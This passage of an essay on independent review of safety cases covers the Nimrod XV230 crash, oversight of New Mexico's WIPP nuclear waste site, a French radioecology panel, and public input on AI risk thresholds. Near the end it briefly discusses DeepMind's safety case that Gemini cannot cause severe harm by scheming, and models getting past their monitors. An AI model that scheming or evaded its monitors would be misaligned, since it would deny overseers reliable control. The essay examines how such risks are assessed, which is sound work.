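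The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In the executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

Haddon-Cave's own independence could also have been questioned. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, noted that the inquiry had no statutory powers, worked on MOD premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. But Haddon-Cave named the people he held responsible, including two former heads of military logistics, and Pennington thought this left no doubt about his independence. QinetiQ, by contrast, was a separate company from BAE but still approved its work.

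### What caused the fire

XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank, run back along the outside of the aircraft and leaked in again further aft. There it touched a pipe carrying air at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no system to put it out.

The manufacturers had created this danger in three steps, fitting the hot pipe in about 1969, connecting it to an extra air conditioning system in about 1979, and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, by Britain's military flying regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, says it is at least as likely as not that every part of XV230 worked as designed on the day. If so, no inspection for broken parts would have found the problem. Someone had to think about how working parts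 could be dangerous together, which is what the MOD wanted a safety case for.

After the report, BAE said that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. BAE was partly right. Enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and an earlier military inquiry considered a leaking fuel coupling as likely a source of the fuel as an overflow. But investigators agreed that the hot pipe ignited the fuel, and the safety case was wrong about the pipe, the overflow and the couplings, so it was flawed wherever the fuel came from.

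### How an open hazard got signed off

BAE had already listed the danger from the hot pipe as Hazard H73. It had to assess each hazard on its list and show how the risk was controlled. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that this work was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. H73 was in both groups. For many of the hazards in these groups, BAE offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

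In 2004 BAE presented its work to the MOD team and QinetiQ at handover meetings. It gave them the impression that the job was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The person QinetiQ sent to the critical meeting was poorly briefed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a later speech, describes the sign-off as taking place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

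QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations. The MOD team also signed off without reading them carefully, and then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself. It rated H73, the fatal hazard, "Tolerable", so the official record showed that someone had considered the hazard and accepted it.

A quick spot check would probably have prevented this. If 40% of the hazards were open, a reviewer who picked five at random would have had about an 8% chance of seeing no open ones (0.6⁵). With ten, the chance would have been 0.6%. The check could easily have missed H73 itself. If the list had 100 hazards, a random sample of ten would have had only a 10% chance of including it. But even without knowing which hazard was deadly, the reviewer could have seen that the work was unfinished and refused to sign until BAE finished it.

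Asking BAE how many hazards were still open would have been even quicker, and would have forced it either to reveal the number or to lie about it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the report's regret that the MOD and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions".

### Mistakes the crews could have corrected

Much of the safety case's information about the aircraft was wrong, so finishing the list would not have been enough. The Military Aviation Authority describes several of the errors.

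| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the area around the hot pipe | The area had neither kind of system |
| The pipe was hot only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
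| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The Nimrods had about 30 such leaks in 1988 alone |

Anyone who compared the estimate with the maintenance records should have noticed the last error. If the estimate were a rate for a whole aircraft, it would mean the RAF had flown 30 million hours in 1988, which would take about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. The estimate would be less absurd as a rate for each coupling, but the regulator still considers it far too optimistic.

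The claim about fire protection did the most harm, because it gave people a reason not to worry about anything else in that part of the aircraft. A reader who believed the system would put out any fire could accept that fuel might sometimes leak or that the pipe might be hotter than expected.

The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, in Scotland, could have corrected BAE on when the pipe was in use and how often the couplings leaked, but they had no part in drawing up the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton.

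The head of the RAF's Air Command, Sir Clive Loader, later insisted that any review of the safety case must involve air and ground crews, because they know most about how the aircraft is flown and have the greatest personal interest in its safety. The people from BAE, the MOD team and QinetiQ were not themselves in danger if they got the safety case wrong.

### Thirty years of safe flying

Haddon-Cave thought the safety case was undermined from the start because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, as it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore saw the safety case as a way to document what they thought they already knew.

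Thirty years is too short a record to be strong evidence about a rare disaster. By the 3/n rule, 30 years without a fire of this kind are compatible with a risk of up to 10% a year. Only about 16 of those years were relevant to the safety case, because the Nimrods had no permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989. Sixteen years without a fire are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 19%. Conditions also changed during that period, as the aircraft aged and the RAF used them more heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

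Earlier incidents had also given warning. Fuel had escaped during mid-air refuelling, and in November 2004 the air conditioning duct connected to the hot pipe burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the burst duct should have been a "wake up call". But people who are already sure an aircraft is safe tend to treat each incident as a repair job. In his speech he called this "normalization of deviance", meaning that people get used to a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet.

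### Savings, reorganisations and a missing chain of command

Years of savings and reorganisations distracted the MOD team. Haddon-Cave traces them to a 1998 defence review in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. The logistics organisation that the team belonged to had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. A former senior officer told him that an ambitious officer had to be on top of airworthiness in the late 1990s, but had to be on top of the budget by 2004.

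Staff had warned about this in July 1998, when a group reviewing the Nimrod fleet reported too few people, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting two months later. When Haddon-Cave visited Kinloss ten years later, the rank and file told him many of the same things.

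BAE was under more direct time pressure. It planned its part of the work badly, then rushed it and cut corners. The MOD team was supporting two wars while also cutting costs and keeping old aircraft in service because their replacements were late. Haddon-Cave accepted that this partly explained why the team's leaders gave the safety case too little attention, but he did not think it excused them.

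It was also unclear who was supposed to check what. The MOD team had a relatively junior person manage the project with too little supervision. It never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. Higher up, the MOD had abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. The leader of the Nimrod team said he felt "abandoned" when that tier disappeared.

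Each of the three organisations could assume that another had done the checking. Suppose each would miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. If they worked independently, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the MOD team and QinetiQ both accepted BAE's conclusions without checking them, the flaw would get through 20% of the time, and the two extra signatures would only make the result look more trustworthy.

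### What more access would have cured

More access would have corrected many of the factual errors. If BAE's engineers had spent a week with the crews at Kinloss, or if the crews had been able to open the safety case on their own computers, someone would probably have noticed that the pipe was hot throughout the flight. Better use of the maintenance records would have corrected the estimate for leaks. QinetiQ could also have visited Kinloss, since it would have had trouble catching such errors from BAE's reports alone.

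The open and unclassified hazards were in BAE's reports. BAE could conceal them only because nobody checked what it presented at the meetings against what it had written. Access alone would not have prevented this, because it would not have made QinetiQ read the reports.

The belief that the Nimrod was safe would probably also have survived. A reviewer who expects to find nothing wrong can read a thousand more pages and become more confident, and long documents make this worse. Haddon-Cave found that some military safety cases were long partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He thought such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

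Access would also not have relieved the pressure on the MOD team or settled who was responsible for what. To address those problems, QinetiQ needed a written job description, enough time, and a clear duty to refuse its signature while hazards were open. Requiring QinetiQ to list the documents it had read might also have helped. A reviewer who had read nothing would have been embarrassed to sign such a list, and the MOD team would have known how little the signature meant.

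QinetiQ was advising the MOD, so it did not depend on BAE for this work, and the MOD's own aircrews would suffer if the aircraft was unsafe. Who paid the reviewer therefore explains less of this failure than it usually would. But the MOD team also wanted to finish the job, and a difficult adviser would have meant more delay and expense. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". When the report came out, QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from it.

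### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considered invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the RAF and its regulator to write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". One of his criticisms of safety cases in general was that their writers set out to argue that an aircraft is safe and rarely examine what might make it unsafe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had a similar concern, and recommended that a safety case argue that the risks are controlled, since no system is absolutely safe.

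The new name does not seem to have caught on. The Military Aviation Authority still calls these documents safety cases. It has found that, even after the reforms that followed the disaster, they too often collect evidence without a coherent argument connecting it, so readers cannot use them to judge safety.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), more directly advises reviewers to try to show that the system is unsafe. A reviewer who wants to confirm that the hot pipe is harmless can stop at the sentence about fire protection, but one who is trying to work out how a fire could start has to find out where fuel could come from, when the pipe is hot and whether the fire protection exists. The outsiders who built counter-cases against Google DeepMind's safety case took much the same approach.

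But a determined critic can find something wrong with any complicated machine. If reviewers report every doubt with the same urgency, the serious ones get lost, as the major hazards did in the safety cases Haddon-Cave criticised. Reviewers therefore also have to judge which objections would change the decision. QinetiQ was far from too critical, though, and even a half-hearted attempt to prove the Nimrod dangerous would have started with the hazards BAE had left open.

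Kelly distinguishes the ability to develop a safety case from the ability to challenge its assumptions, and thinks the second is too often missing. He and his colleague Ibrahim Habli warn that diagrams can create an "illusion of truth". A box in a diagram may contain the claim that all identified hazards have been dealt with, with the hazard log as evidence. The diagram looks complete even if 40% of the hazards are unresolved, and the reviewer has to open the log to find that out.

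British railways had a similar problem before the Nimrod safety case was finished. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former inspector of railways testified that auditors tended to chase paper trails when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The audits required in Illinois also largely leave out that question.

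### Are safety cases themselves the problem?

Haddon-Cave blamed a safety case that people had prepared and reviewed badly, and recommended that the MOD keep using safety cases in a slimmed-down form. Some critics blame the method more than the people who used it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. It gives the Nimrod as an example and says Haddon-Cave's report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, which goes further than his own view.

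In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". The safety consultant Peter Wilkinson, in an identically titled review of her paper, called this a "bold statement". It had attracted particular attention in the United States, where people were debating whether to adopt safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster.

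Even if the accident rates are right, they can't show that safety cases cause accidents. Britain required safety cases offshore in 1992 because an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform had killed 167 people four years earlier. Dangerous industries are more likely to have such disasters, and so more likely to adopt safety cases. Suppose an oil industry has 10 serious accidents a year, adopts safety cases and then has 6, while a safer industry without them has 2. The oil industry still has three times as many accidents as the safer one, even though its own number fell by 40%.

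That fall wouldn't prove that safety cases work either. After a disaster, companies usually also replace managers, buy better equipment and get more attention from inspectors, any of which could reduce accidents.

### How often reviewers catch a bad argument

Many industries use safety cases, but there is little empirical evidence about what they achieve. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases, and surveyed methods for evaluating them. A further review in 2017 reported many of the benefits that supporters claim. Such examples can show that engineers find the method practical, but not how often reviewers notice that an argument is wrong, or whether the systems would have been less safe without an assurance case.

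Bad safety cases are not unusual in Britain. The country's workplace safety regulator has found real ones that omitted major hazards, made unjustified assumptions, or used assertions in place of reasoning. But we don't know how many bad ones it missed. Finding 30 would be a very good result if there were 32 in total, and a very bad one if there were 300. In the Nimrod's case the independent review missed the fault, and we know this only because an aircraft exploded. This shows that independent review can go badly wrong, but we can't tell from one failure how often it does.

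Researchers could measure this by planting known fallacies in realistic safety arguments, such as the inference that an aircraft is safe because it has not yet crashed, and counting how many the reviewers find. They would also need to include sound arguments, to identify reviewers who find every fallacy only because they object to everything.

Such an experiment could also test Leveson's advice. Suppose ordinary reviewers catch a planted fallacy 50% of the time, and reviewers told to prove the system unsafe catch it 70% of the time. If each reviewer judged one argument, researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. Finding 186 qualified people would be hard in most industries. Students would be easier to recruit, but they might miss flaws that an experienced engineer would see at once, or notice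 a textbook fallacy that an engineer has learned to overlook.

Even a good experiment would probably overstate how well reviewers do at work, because participants know that someone is checking them and they have to read the argument. If reviewers catch 70% of serious flaws when they read a safety case properly, but do so only half the time, they will catch about 35% in practice. QinetiQ's engineers might have done well in such an experiment, but they signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading it.

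## New Mexico's nuclear waste site: experts working for the affected public

From 1978 to 2004, a small team of scientists and engineers called the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG) checked the federal government's safety analysis of its plan to bury nuclear waste in New Mexico. The EEG did this on the state's behalf, whereas no reviewer worked for the Nimrod's crews, who had the most to lose if the aircraft's safety case was wrong.

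The US Department of Energy (DOE) built the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in a thick bed of salt 655 metres underground, about 40 km east of Carlsbad. It takes waste from nuclear weapons production, mostly rags, tools, protective clothing and sludge contaminated with plutonium and similar elements. The salt slowly creeps inward and should eventually seal the waste in. DOE also wrote the safety analysis, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to decide whether the repository met federal limits.

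### Paid by the department it criticised

The EEG's director, Robert Neill, wrote in the foreword to a 1986 report that DOE funded the group entirely, through a contract with the state's health department. The EEG was part of that department and had a staff of twelve, including engineers, a geologist, a hydrogeologist and a librarian. Neill described it as neither a proponent nor an opponent of WIPP.

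DOE did not choose the staff of the Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG), decide which issues it examined or approve its reports before publication, according to the Southwest Research and Information Center. The Center is a local advocacy group that campaigns against expanding WIPP and has no reason to favour DOE, so its account is fairly good evidence that the EEG was independent of DOE. The EEG told a hearing on WIPP that a federal defence law for 1989 then assigned it to a state university, the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology.

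Congress wrote the EEG's main rights into law in the *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Land Withdrawal Act* (1992). DOE had to give the EEG "free and timely access to data" on health, safety and the environment, and show it preliminary reports. It also had to let the EEG attend meetings with expert panels and peer reviewers where practicable. The EEG could publish its own analysis of almost any part of the project, including transport, operations and long-term safety. The section of the Act that grants these rights gives DOE no power to read the EEG's reports before publication or remove anything from them.

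Congress also required DOE to publish an analysis of WIPP's long-term safety every two years during a planned test phase. If the EEG sent written comments within 120 days, DOE had another 120 days to reply in writing. But the test phase would begin only when waste arrived for experiments, and DOE cancelled those experiments in 1993, so these requirements probably never took effect. The EEG still got some written answers through EPA's review. For example, a document list from EPA (2015) includes a reply to Neill's point about how the models represented fluid flow, written by Sandia National Laboratories, which did much of DOE's scientific work.

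### A calculation about the next 10,000 years

EPA's rules limit how much radioactive material may escape from WIPP in 10,000 years. Because nobody can predict exactly what will happen over that time, the rules express the limit as probabilities. The chance that total releases exceed a set amount must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance that they exceed ten times that amount must be less than 1 in 1,000.

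To show that WIPP would comply, DOE listed ways the waste might get out, estimated how likely each was and how much it would release, and combined the results. In many of these scenarios, people have forgotten that the waste is there. The area has oil, gas and potash, so someone might drill through the repository, pump fluid into the ground nearby or mine above it.

Suppose DOE simulates 10,000 possible futures. In 900 of them, releases exceed the set amount, and in 12 of those they exceed ten times that amount. The repository passes the first test, because 900 is less than a tenth of 10,000, but it fails the second, which allows fewer than 10. The result depends heavily on a few rare futures with very large releases, for which there is the least evidence.

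EPA independently tested DOE's calculations before it decided. But a repeated calculation can rely on the same mistaken assumptions about the geology, so a reviewer also has to consider what DOE might have missed underground.

### The borehole that stopped 85 metres short

In one of the worst scenarios, a driller would go through the waste and then hit pressurised brine (salty water) in the rock below. The brine could rush up the hole and carry waste to the surface. DOE had already moved the repository once, after a borehole at an earlier location struck pressurised brine.

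In 1978 DOE drilled a borehole called WIPP-12 near the planned repository and stopped at the bottom of the salt bed, at 834.5 metres. In 1981 it declared that it had studied the site adequately. The EEG recommended drilling deeper, and late that year the drillers hit pressurised brine at 919.5 metres. Neill and Chaturvedi report in *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP* that DOE moved the repository 2 km south at the EEG's recommendation.

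Both men worked for the EEG, so they are describing their own organization's success, but they don't exaggerate it. They write that the brine seems to extend under the new location too, and that the advantage of moving was the less disturbed rock there. The larger benefit was probably that DOE now had to account for the brine in its calculation.

After New Mexico's attorney general sued DOE, the department agreed in a 1981 settlement to carry out further field and laboratory studies that the EEG had recommended, which gave the EEG's advice legal force. Two years later the EEG reviewed the results and expressed confidence in the site, but asked for more work on the brine and on water flow in the rock above the salt.

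The EEG's other major intervention at the site was over the test phase, in which DOE wanted to put waste into WIPP before showing that it was a suitable permanent repository. The plan shrank from up to 200,000 drums in 1982 to 100 by 1993. The EEG and other reviewers objected that these experiments had too little scientific justification, and it would have been hard to guarantee that DOE could get the waste out again. DOE gave up the idea in October 1993 and committed to proving compliance first.

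### The argument over the truck container

In the 1980s DOE designed a container called TRUPACT-I to carry the waste to New Mexico, in about 24,000 shipments over 20 years. It had only one sealed layer around the waste, and it continuously vented gas through filters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear material, required two layers for most shipments with more than 20 curies of plutonium and did not allow venting. But DOE could approve its own containers if it judged them to be as safe as the commission's rules required.

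DOE argued that a second layer was unnecessary and expensive. A heavier container would also hold less waste, so DOE expected to need 30% more shipments, or about 7,200 extra trips, and it predicted that some of those trips would end in fatal crashes. This was a serious argument, because a road accident can kill people even if no radiation escapes. The EEG thought shipments would rise by only 5% to 10%.

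The EEG set out its case in a 1986 report, which its later director attached to a letter to the commission (Silva, 2000). The EEG estimated that a second layer would reduce the number of accidents releasing radioactive material over the life of the project from 12 to 0.02. It also estimated that a very severe accident, though unlikely, could eventually cause 10 to 30 cancer deaths with the existing design, and that a second layer would prevent at least 60% to 80% of them. The EEG also worried about the vents, because a filter might fail and a severe accident might break the container there. DOE had added the vents partly because radiation in the waste produces hydrogen, which can explode. The EEG suggested absorbing the hydrogen chemically instead.

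In May 1986, while the EEG was still writing its report, DOE announced that it would try to redesign the container with two layers and no vents. But it then paid for an outside panel to consider whether these changes were needed. The EEG took this as a sign that DOE still had doubts, and published its report in June.

DOE eventually replaced the container with TRUPACT-II, which has two layers and no vents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified it. The figures in Silva's letter let readers compare one truckload of each container.

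| | TRUPACT-I | TRUPACT-II |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of containment | One, vented | Two, sealed |
| Drums per truck | 36 | 42 |
| Cost of the containers on one truck | $760,000 | $675,000 |
| Empty weight | 34,600 pounds | 35,955 pounds |

Of the first 89 shipments, 21% would have been limited by weight to about 35 drums, which lowers the average to about 40.5 drums per shipment. That is still more than the old container could carry, so about 11% fewer trips would be needed. Both sides had expected the number of trips to rise.

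This doesn't mean a second layer saves money, because DOE also changed the container from a box to a cylinder, and a cylinder with one layer might have been cheaper still. Silva conceded that the expected safety benefits were "largely subjective", though he was convinced there were some. The figures do show that DOE was wrong to say two layers would mean far more trucks on the road.

The EEG deserves only part of the credit for the redesign, since it was asking DOE to meet an existing rule. But it had been urging DOE to do so since 1983 and had done the calculations needed to address DOE's objection. In the 1992 Act, Congress required the commission to certify every container used for WIPP, so DOE could no longer approve its own.

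### A criticism that EPA rejected

DOE applied for certification in October 1996, and a year later EPA proposed to grant it. EPA then took comments for 120 days and held hearings in Carlsbad, Albuquerque and Santa Fe. It considered about 1,400 written and oral comments, according to EPA (2015).

DOE planned to fill the four shafts that connect the repository to the surface with layers of concrete, asphalt, clay and crushed salt when WIPP closed, and it relied on the salt as the main long-term barrier. Some commenters thought that water might dissolve the salt. They argued that the rock above the repository has karst features, which are channels and cavities dissolved by water, and so could not be relied on to slow radioactive material down.

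EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1998) explains why the agency rejected this. All the groundwater from the top of the salt bed downward is already saturated with salt, so it can't dissolve any more. Fresher water would have to come from above, through or around 490 feet of concrete, asphalt and clay. It would also need somewhere to go after dissolving some salt, but below the 550-foot salt column it would meet another water stop, 100 feet of clay and a concrete plug. Even if it got past these, it would remove only a small part of the column, and the surrounding salt would creep inward and close the gap. DOE's calculation had also left out several effects that would hold water back, such as the clay swelling.

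This is a good answer because a critic can dispute each step, for instance by showing that water could travel around the seals through damaged rock. EPA's answer to another objection, that nobody had tested the seals, is less convincing. EPA replied that builders commonly use all the materials except salt, and that DOE had tested the salt extensively. Those tests can show how compacted salt behaves over a few years, but the claim about 10,000 years still rests on theory.

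The EEG published its full evaluation of WIPP's compliance in March 1998 (Neill, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 1998). EPA certified the site in May, but the EEG continued to list issues it wanted resolved before it could have a high level of confidence in the repository. Opponents of the decision had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

EPA attached four conditions to the certificate, all of which were already in its proposal. DOE had described four possible designs for the barriers between groups of storage rooms without choosing one. EPA had based its decision on the strongest, so it required DOE to build that one, using concrete made with salt water. EPA also required other sites to get its approval for their waste checks before they could ship anything. In response to comments, EPA wrote this approval process into its regulations and decided to announce its scheduled inspections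 in advance.

### What people couldn't raise at a hearing

EPA gave the public more chances to comment than the law required and published detailed replies. But it could consider only whether WIPP met the disposal rules. When people asked whether there were better ways to deal with the waste, EPA answered that Congress had not given it the power to choose another method. It also treated emotional pleas and comments about anyone's motives as irrelevant.

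Many people worried about trucks carrying radioactive waste past their homes, but EPA told them that other agencies regulated transport. Residents who raised this at a hearing therefore had little hope of changing anything there. The EEG, by contrast, had begun disputing the container's design more than ten years earlier.

The EEG's other big advantage was starting early. By the time of the hearings, DOE had chosen the location, dug the shafts and written its application. When the EEG started in 1978, someone could still suggest drilling a borehole deeper. Few residents could have made that suggestion at any date, and a panel of lay people would have needed its own technical reviewers to make it.

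The EEG also took its own measurements. From the mid-1980s it sampled air, water and soil at the site and in nearby communities, so by the time the first waste arrived in March 1999 it had well over a decade of readings. If someone later finds plutonium in a Carlsbad garden, those readings can help show whether it was there before WIPP opened. (There was other contamination to rule out, because the government had set off a nuclear explosion underground in the same area in 1961.)

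Some commenters doubted that EPA's contractors had the necessary skills or were free from conflicts of interest, and asked for their names. EPA refused at first because contractors usually treat such information as confidential. In January 1998, with the contractors' permission, it released the names and qualifications, while maintaining that they had no bearing on its decision. New Mexicans already knew who worked for the EEG, because its reports listed the staff's names. The EEG distributed about 90 of these reports free and regularly reported in public to legislative committees.

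However, the EEG did not advocate for people who wanted to stop WIPP altogether. It often helped DOE by finding weaknesses that DOE could then fix, and it also published reassuring results, including a 1990 analysis that found low radiation doses from normal transport. The state chose the EEG on its residents' behalf, and residents who disagreed with it had no second team of experts to turn to.

### How DOE ended it

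Congress protected the EEG's access to data and its right to publish, but not its budget. The 1981 agreement between New Mexico and DOE only required the department to "assist the State in obtaining the resources necessary" for an independent review, and set no amount. The EEG had no line of its own in the federal budget, so DOE could decide how much to give it, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004).

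DOE raised the EEG's budget to $2 million in fiscal year 2002 after the EEG complained that about $1.5 million was too little. In April 2003, DOE said it would cut the budget to $918,000. After some debate, it paid $1.6 million for fiscal 2003 and let the EEG keep its staff by borrowing against the next year's money. DOE allotted $1.5 million for fiscal 2004, but the EEG ran out of money in April 2004 and closed. If it was still spending $2 million a year, it had borrowed about $400,000 of the 2004 money, and the remaining $1.1 million would have lasted a little over six months from the start of the fiscal year in October.

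DOE blamed the EEG's financial management. The activist newsletter *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group* suggested that DOE was retaliating. At the time, WIPP was due for the first of EPA's five-yearly compliance reviews, New Mexico was fighting DOE's plan to send highly radioactive sludge to the site, and a senator had proposed ending the state's power to inspect waste containers. Tom Udall, a congressman from New Mexico, said DOE had "never really liked the EEG or its independence".

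Neither explanation is proven. The EEG did keep more staff than its budget could support, but it had DOE's permission, and DOE had already changed the budget several times. DOE had also funded the EEG through 26 years of criticism, which is some evidence that it didn't close the EEG to silence it. Whatever its motive, DOE could close the EEG without amending the 1992 Act or giving a reason that a court would examine.

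Saving money was not a strong reason by itself to close the EEG. Even at $2 million in each of its 26 years, almost certainly more than it received, the EEG would have cost $52 million, or about 0.3% of WIPP's estimated cost of $19 billion. New Mexico might have been able to pay for it. The 1992 Act authorised payments to the state of $20 million a year for 15 years once shipments began, and allowed some of this to go to independent environmental studies. If Congress provided the full amount, a tenth of one year's payment would have kept the EEG open for a year.

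Some outside checking has continued. A contractor, Pecos Management Services, has reviewed WIPP's design, construction and operations. In June 2026 DOE gave a state bureau $2.2 million to monitor water, soil, plants and air around the site, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Awards $2.2 Million Financial Assistance Grant to New Mexico Environment Department* (2026). Sampling like this can detect a leak, but it can't show whether the calculation for the next 10,000 years is right.

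### North Cotentin: critics and operators on one panel

France tried a different design in the late 1990s. In 1997 the epidemiologists Dominique Pobel and Jean-François Viel reported a possible link between leukaemia in young people and time spent on beaches near La Hague, a plant in Normandy that reprocesses used nuclear fuel. The environment and health ministers set up the North Cotentin Radioecology Group to investigate. It had to estimate how much radiation people under 25 in the district around the plant had received from the area's nuclear sites between 1978 and 1996, and how many leukaemia cases this would have caused.

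Annie Sugier, of the state's nuclear safety institute, chaired a panel of about 50 experts from the companies that ran the sites, public bodies, and associations critical of the nuclear industry. They checked the operators' records of what the sites had released and compared them with measurements from the environment.

In 1999 the group estimated that routine releases would have caused about 0.0014 leukaemia cases, or about 0.002 with accidents included. Doctors had recorded four cases in the district. The estimate would have to be about 500 times too low for the nuclear sites to have caused even one of them. Most members concluded that the releases were unlikely to explain the cases.

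Some members, including experts from the critical associations, would not endorse that conclusion because the figure was a best estimate and the group had not yet worked out how uncertain it was. The group recorded this objection alongside its result, then published the missing analysis in 2002. The estimate remained far below one case.

Local people therefore got an estimate that the industry's critics had helped to produce, which neither a hearing nor the EEG could offer. The critics accepted much of the work and objected to a specific gap, so a parent in the district could see that the remaining dispute was about the margin of error, not about whether the operators had hidden their releases.

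In return, the critics had to spend years on a study whose question the ministers had chosen, and they lent some of their credibility to a result they partly disagreed with. The group could explain only what past releases had probably done, and reviewing new plans for the plant was not its job. The EEG did review new plans at WIPP, and its staff could follow a problem for years and choose what to examine next.

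## What the public has been asked about AI risk

Experts can estimate how much radiation a nuclear plant has released or how often a model gets past its monitors, but they have no special authority on whether other people should have to accept the result. Google DeepMind at least partly agrees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* quotes the company as writing that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and is "the purview of society". There is little sign that AI developers have asked the public to decide this, and the public has not done so.

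### Why the claim stays undefined

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Whether this is true could depend on how severe harm is defined. The table applies three definitions to four invented accidents. The definitions come from the Illinois law, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and DeepMind's outside reviewers, who had to choose their own.

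| Invented accident | Illinois | DeepMind's reviewers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people die | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| 150 people die | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| $5 billion of property damage, nobody hurt | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| 3,000 people die | Counts | Counts | Counts |

If Gemini could cause the first three accidents but not the fourth, DeepMind's claim would be true by OpenAI's definition and false by the other two. More testing can't settle this, because testers first need to know which accidents to rule out.

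Someone also has to decide what probability of severe harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives examples of limits set in other industries. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. If a risk falls between those figures, a regulator might judge it by whether it is as low as reasonably practicable, or whether the people affected have consented to it.

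One way for a developer to decide how much risk to tolerate is to consult the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it had made this decision. The paper found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or regulators, or had justified departing from the norms of other industries. The company might have consulted them without saying so publicly, but then outsiders can't know what they said.

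*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a socially accepted tolerance for risk, developers can describe thresholds that nobody can verify in the language of safety engineering. This criticism applies more to a threshold like "severe harm" than to a sketch like Buhl and colleagues', which at least gives a number that others can reject.

### Which questions need an expert

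People without technical training can understand some of the most important questions in a safety case, though much of the case is beyond them. The table divides the safety case for Fern, Larch's chat assistant, this way.

| Subject | Needs technical skill | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How many people could the gas kill? | Do lasting injuries or months of public fear count too? |
| Limit on risk | How many more attacks would Larch's limit allow? | Are Fern's benefits worth that many? |
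| Who bears the risk | Which places are likely targets? | Is it fair to put commuters at risk for the benefit of Larch and its customers? |
| Settings | Does the filter work in every language? | Where do people use Fern that Larch hasn't thought of? |

Lay people need help from experts to answer some of the questions on the right. Larch's limit is that Fern may raise a person's chance of making the gas by no more than 5 percentage points. Few people could say whether that is too much. Suppose 200 people a year try to make the gas, and 10% of them succeed with a search engine. The limit would allow Fern to raise the number of successes from 20 a year to 30. If only two people a year try, it would allow one more success every ten years. An expert has to estimate the number of attempts, but that estimate doesn't determine whether either increase is acceptable.

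Even some choices that look technical are partly about values, including how sure to be before exposing strangers to a risk. Statisticians usually report 95% confidence intervals, but people who might breathe the gas could reasonably ask for 99%. To get a 99% interval as narrow as the 95% one, Larch would need about 73% more volunteers.

Lay people may know more than experts about the settings where an AI system is used. A teacher might point out that pupils use their parents' accounts, just as crews of the Nimrod aircraft could have told BAE when the hot pipe was in use.

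In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) similarly argues that assemblies should judge which risks are acceptable and leave specialists to diagnose technical incidents.

### What surveys ask

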